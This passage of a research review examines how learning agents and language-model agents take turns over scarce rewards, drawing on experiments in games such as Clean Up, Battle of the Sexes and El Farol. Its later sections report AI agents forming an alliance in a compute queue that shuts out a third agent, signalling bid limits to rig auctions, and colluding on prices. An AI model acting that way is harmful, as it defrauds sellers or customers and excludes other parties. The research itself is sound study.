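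The same rule could backfire in a contest with only one winner. Suppose A wins 100 in the first contest, B yields, and only A reports its reward. B's average is 0, so the difference is −100, and A ends up with 0 and B with 100. Each agent would then rather yield than win, and if both yield, neither gets the reward. The problem eases once they are taking turns. If B's average is 50, for example, each ends up with 50. But the rule doesn't help them start taking turns, because it rewards an agent for yielding without settling which of them should yield.

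### Altruism and fairness among recent learners

Agents don't necessarily do better when they share rewards more widely. In *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*, Dolan, Aloor and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated satellites to fly to separate destinations without colliding. When each satellite received the sum of all three satellites' rewards, all three arrived in 41% of episodes. When each shared rewards only with satellites acting at the same moment, the figure rose to 97%, and collisions per satellite fell from 1.21 to 0.45 per episode. Narrower sharing probably made it easier for a satellite to learn the effects of its own actions. Since each satellite had its own destination, none had to give up its goal, and the researchers didn't measure which ones gave way.

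A study of two agents in Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, compares sharing with other changes to the agents' rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* appeared online in 2026 but has the header of a 2022 conference, so the experiments may be several years old. There were ten trials for each type of agent, in a version of the game where half of all cleaning attempts failed:

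| What each agent maximises | Both clean | Only one cleans | Neither cleans | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| The group's average reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Its own reward, minus penalties for inequality | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| A combination of altruism and fairness | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

Sharing everything raised the total reward by half compared with selfish agents, but it also made the split of the apples more unequal, and one agent still did all the cleaning in every trial. The equality scores imply that the richer agent collected about 83% of the total when both were selfish and 97% when they maximised the group's average.

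The penalties for inequality made little difference to the total, which was 0.14 compared with 0.12 for selfish agents. In Commons Harvest, where agents must avoid stripping patches of apples, the two kinds of agent were again close, at 0.43 and 0.49, though each figure comes from a single run. Such penalties can lead an agent to share apples without doing more of the work that makes them grow.

The combined preference did best in both games. It uses a formula from economics that gives an agent the utility

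(0.3 · own^ρ + 0.7 · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' expected future rewards. The exponent ρ is 0.2 in Clean Up. At ρ = 1, this would be an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values favour an even split. An agent values a split of 50 and 50 at 50. If it gets 100 and the other nothing, the utility is only 0.2, and if the other gets 100, it is 16.8.

For an exclusive reward, the effect of this preference would depend on how long the agent adds up rewards. If the agents alternate over two contests, each gets a reward of 100 and a utility of 100, so the agent strongly prefers alternation to a monopoly. Within one contest, only one agent can win. If a collision gives each agent 20, the agent's utility is 20 from colliding and 16.8 from yielding to the winner. An agent that compared rewards only within each contest would therefore rather collide than yield, even though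 it gives the other agent more weight than itself.

### Who pays for cooperation

The most informative recent experiments are by Mohamed and colleagues, because they also measured how much each agent gave up to cooperate. They compared agents that see one another's rewards with agents that estimate those rewards using a model of their own reward.

In Clean Up with five agents, benevolent agents collected the most apples in total, 1,530 per episode. These agents valued the others' average reward as well as their own and could see the true rewards. But the poorest agent got nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned.

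By contrast, agents that disliked inequality and estimated the others' rewards each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, but their total was about 12% lower. They also estimated how well each of the others would do in future. Mohamed and colleagues think this prevented a mistake that agents make when they look only at past rewards. An agent that has just eaten an apple seems to be ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. With a strong enough penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether.

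This result shows that a fairness preference can lead agents to share unpleasant work, at least when they also look ahead. In the two-agent study, by contrast, a dislike of inequality rarely got both agents to clean. Mohamed and colleagues measured each agent's share of the cleaning but not whether the agents followed any order. When agents could see only part of the map, cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed, and removing the estimates of future rewards partly restored it.

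Their version of Escape Room is closer to a test of turn-taking. With five agents, at least three have to pull the lever at the same time, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and collect 10 each. The best total is therefore 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Benevolent agents and inequality-averse agents both reached 17, even when they had to estimate the others' rewards, but in each group the same agents always pulled the lever.

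Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated rewards over past episodes, which made further gains worth less to an agent that had been ahead. This spread the sacrifice among the agents, but their total reward fell to about a quarter of the optimum. According to Mohamed and colleagues, this happened because nothing indicated which agent should make the sacrifice in a particular episode.

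A calculation supports them. Suppose five identical agents independently choose between the lever and the door, each with the same probability of choosing the lever. Even at the best probability, about 0.64, their expected total from one attempt is only 6.6 out of a possible 17, because sometimes too few or too many of them pull the lever. The record gave the agents a reason to share the burden of pulling the lever, but it affected only how they learned, and they could not see it when choosing an action. Mohamed and colleagues propose letting the agents see it so that they could use it to decide whose turn it is.

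## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models learn from text written by people, which includes many descriptions of taking turns. An agent built on one may therefore start with this idea, which a Q-learner has to discover by trial and error. In most experiments, the agent gets no further training, so it can adapt only by using a record of earlier rounds. A program sends it this record and the rules in a text prompt, and the agent replies with a move.

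### Recognising a pattern without following it

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, text-davinci-003, text-davinci-002, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B in ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they go separately, neither gets anything.

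Insisting on one's own favourite corresponds to rushing, and accepting the other player's favourite corresponds to yielding. The payoffs are those of a contest with r = 17, c = 0 and a share s of 7/17 (about 0.41). A player that yields to an insistent partner earns 7 immediately, so yielding should be much easier here than when the reward is exclusive.

The models played one another and some simple programs, one of which alternated between the two options, as people often do. Against this program, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so the two picked the same option only half the time. GPT-4 earned 50 points but would have earned 85 by alternating in step with the program. Rewording the prompt didn't help, and GPT-4 still never alternated when the researchers changed the payoffs.

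Yet GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards when playing and from round 3 when only watching. When it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5. In the ordinary version, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it could not write out any reasoning first. The failure may therefore be due as much to the answer format as to the model.

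The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4. People scored higher and coordinated more often with the version that predicted first. In the games against the alternating program, though, GPT-4 only had to adapt to a fixed schedule, which is easier than two models having to establish one.

### What newer models do

All five of those models date from 2023 or earlier. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet approached perfect coordination by the end of the game, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Letting agents exchange messages doesn't reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents playing in English or Arabic often did slightly better without messages.

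*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. Their coordination rates were all between 0.62 and 0.85. However, a coordination rate doesn't show which player benefits more. In Battle of the Sexes, a pair that always goes to the football coordinates perfectly, but the player who prefers football gets the larger reward every time.

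Copies of the same model, like any identical players, need some difference between them to decide who yields. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves without communicating. They scored the best joint result as 1, the worst as −1 and the worst symmetric equilibrium as 0. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 because the copies tended to make the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

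That score is too high for copies that can't tell themselves apart. If two copies choose between two actions with the same probabilities, they differ at most half the time, which gives a score of 0. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but also describe querying them as Players 1 and 2. The better models may well have used those labels. A rule such as "Player 1 goes first" would settle a single contest, but would create a monopoly if the copies used it every time.

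### One place for three agents

The El Farol experiments of Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, include a version with three agents and room for only one. An agent gained a point if it went and found room, or if it stayed at home and the bar was overcrowded. Otherwise it lost a point. It could see attendance over the previous five to ten rounds and its own results. In some runs, the researchers gave all three agents the same personality by adding a sentence or two to their prompts:

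| Agents | Rounds with overcrowding |
|---|---|
| Random, each going a third of the time | 25.9% |
| Random, each going half the time | 50.0% |
| All cautious | 25.0% |
| All contrarian | 70.0% |
| All expecting recent patterns to continue | 81.0% |
| All optimistic | 89.0% |

The cautious agents avoided overcrowding about as well as the better random baseline, but not necessarily by taking turns. Across all 43 runs of the study, Mori and Johnson classed 38 of the 154 agents as conservative, and cautious prompts often produced this type. Conservative agents rarely went, and their longest wait for a place averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them never got a place in 100 rounds. Another 42 agents went more often and got a place fairly regularly, and their longest wait averaged 10.6 rounds.

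The payoffs gave agents little reason to take turns. An agent that stayed at home while another went alone lost a point, the same as if it had joined a crowd. The group's total was −1 whether one or two agents went, so overcrowding lowered the total only when all three went. The game therefore resembles a contest for an exclusive reward less than its single place suggests.

With four agents and two places, larger models overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for random agents. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs differed in ways besides model size. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They place 19 of 20 agents from large-model runs with four agents in a group that joined an overcrowded bar in 21% of rounds on average. If these are the same runs, overcrowding in 72.5% of rounds would require an average of at least 54% across all agents.

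Better evidence that stronger models crowd together comes from Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*. They used the Minority Game, in which agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose the weaker agents choose a predictable side with probability 1/2 + ε, and the stronger ones choose the opposite side with probability q. The stronger agents win as long as their share of the population is below

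f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this share is 25%. Above it, they make their own side the crowded one. They could still keep an advantage if some of them yielded by taking the losing side, for instance in rotation.

In a pilot with 11 agents, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small advantage over agents using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage vanished with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The Pro agents had moved together instead of sharing the winning side. Each could see its own past choices and results, which could have helped the copies act differently from one another. Giving each one a private random number didn't restore the advantage, because few of their choices followed the number.

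People seem to diverge more easily than copies of a model. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) in which copies of a model, rewarded for choosing differently, still made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

### An alliance in a queue

In an experiment with a scarce resource, language-model agents exchanged favours in a way that disadvantaged another agent. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, put agents A, B and C in a queue for one graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 an hour, and later hours cost $150. Each agent started with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and received $500 for completing that stage.

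An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue. It could also "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. A guaranteed C in four of six trials and never guaranteed B, which was already next. C guaranteed A in four of the six trials and B in the other two. In one log, C explained its choice by writing, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance."

When guarantees were free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours between them. With a fee of $80, Huang and colleagues report a shorter alliance and fewer monopolies. They count a monopoly only if some of the agents use all the cheap hours and another can't finish. Working through the prices and durations gives a less favourable view of the fee:

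| Rule | Order of completed stages | Cheap hours used | Agents that finish both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantees | A, B, C | 18 | None |
| Free guarantees | A, C, A, C | 20 | A and C |
| $80 guarantees | A, C, A | 16 | A |

In the last case, B is at the front of the queue with four hours left at the lower price, but its first stage takes six hours and it can't afford the higher price. C could have used those four hours but had to wait behind B. The fee therefore prevents a monopoly as the researchers define it, but fewer agents finish and B is no better off.

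The 20 cheap hours are enough for only two complete jobs, so even the most productive schedule leaves an agent out. The experiment shows that these agents can reciprocate within a few moves, which simple learners struggle to do. But when A guaranteed C a place for free, it gave away B's place and lost nothing itself, because it was going to the back of the queue anyway.

### When yielding is collusion

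Agents that yield at a narrow bridge avoid a collision that would benefit nobody. Market competition does benefit customers, so agents that hold back from competing may gain at the customers' expense.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about preventing AI systems from learning harmful multi-step plans, but an appendix describes an experiment in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each agent had a maximum price for each auction, and its reward for winning was that maximum minus the price it paid. Each had the higher maximum in half of the auctions.

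Suppose A's limit is 100 and B's is 60 in one auction, and the limits are reversed in the next. If both bid up to their limits, each wins once at a price of about 60 and gains 40. If the agent with the lower limit holds back each time, the other can win for a penny and gain almost 100. The agents' extra gains come entirely from the seller, whose income from the two auctions falls from about 120 to almost nothing. When firms take turns winning auctions this way, economists call it bid rotation, a form of collusion.

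Farquhar and colleagues expected agents to learn such an arrangement through ordinary reinforcement learning across all the auctions in an episode. The agents did explore it, with some telling each other their limits and others signalling them by opening at 0.0001 for a high limit or 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards rose sharply when both held down their bids, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits. Agents that learned from only one auction at a time also ended up bidding up to their limits.

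Farquhar and colleagues don't name the model they trained, but it was probably a language model, because the agents wrote comments to each other and the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the paper's two other text-based tasks. In one respect, this was a fairer test than the Honey-Jar experiments because learning covered the whole series of contests. But the researchers call the results inconclusive and suspect that the long episodes and simultaneous learning kept the agents from reaching a stable arrangement.

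Collusion emerged in some of the pricing experiments by Huang and colleagues. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10 per item, set prices for ten rounds and could send one another messages. The seller with the lowest price made the whole sale, and tied sellers split it. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more.

This happened in one of five runs with basic prompts, none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five when it also gave them a patient personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to establish each prompt's effect. Still, patience can support high prices in the same way that it supports alternation, because a seller that undercuts the others risks losing later profits. A researcher who looked only at the sellers' earnings would count these high prices as successful cooperation.

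### Instructed, recalled or learned

Language-model agents may yield because the prompt encourages it, because they reproduce a convention from their training text, or because they have learned that yielding brings more reward.

Researchers can measure the effect of instructions by changing the prompt while keeping the game the same. Mori and Johnson's personality prompts had a large effect. Other prompts contain much of the solution. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an El Farol prompt instructs agents to stay at home if they expect too many others to go and states that the group does best with attendance just under 70%, so an agent that stays at home may only be following this advice.

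It is hard to tell whether an agent recalls a convention or works it out from the payoffs. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) suggests that language models can bring cultural context and social norms to a game. Akata and colleagues labelled the options with neutral letters so that the option names would give no cues, but a model might still recognise a famous game from its payoffs. A clearer test would use a contest in which taking turns lowers everyone's reward, such as one with c above r/2. An agent that still took turns would probably be recalling a convention.

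The last round of a game can also help show why an agent yields, because yielding then can't earn it a later turn. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, as if it had cooperated only to benefit in later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. That suggests a general tendency to cooperate, although Affonso notes that the model may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Researchers could make the same comparison in contests where only one agent can get the reward.

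These experiments don't show whether repeated reward would teach a language model to yield. In all but the auctions, rewards appear only as text in the prompt. An agent may adapt to them during a game, but its network doesn't change and it starts the next game afresh. Researchers could test learning directly by training two copies of a model on repeated contests for a reward only one can win, and comparing how often they take turns before and after training.
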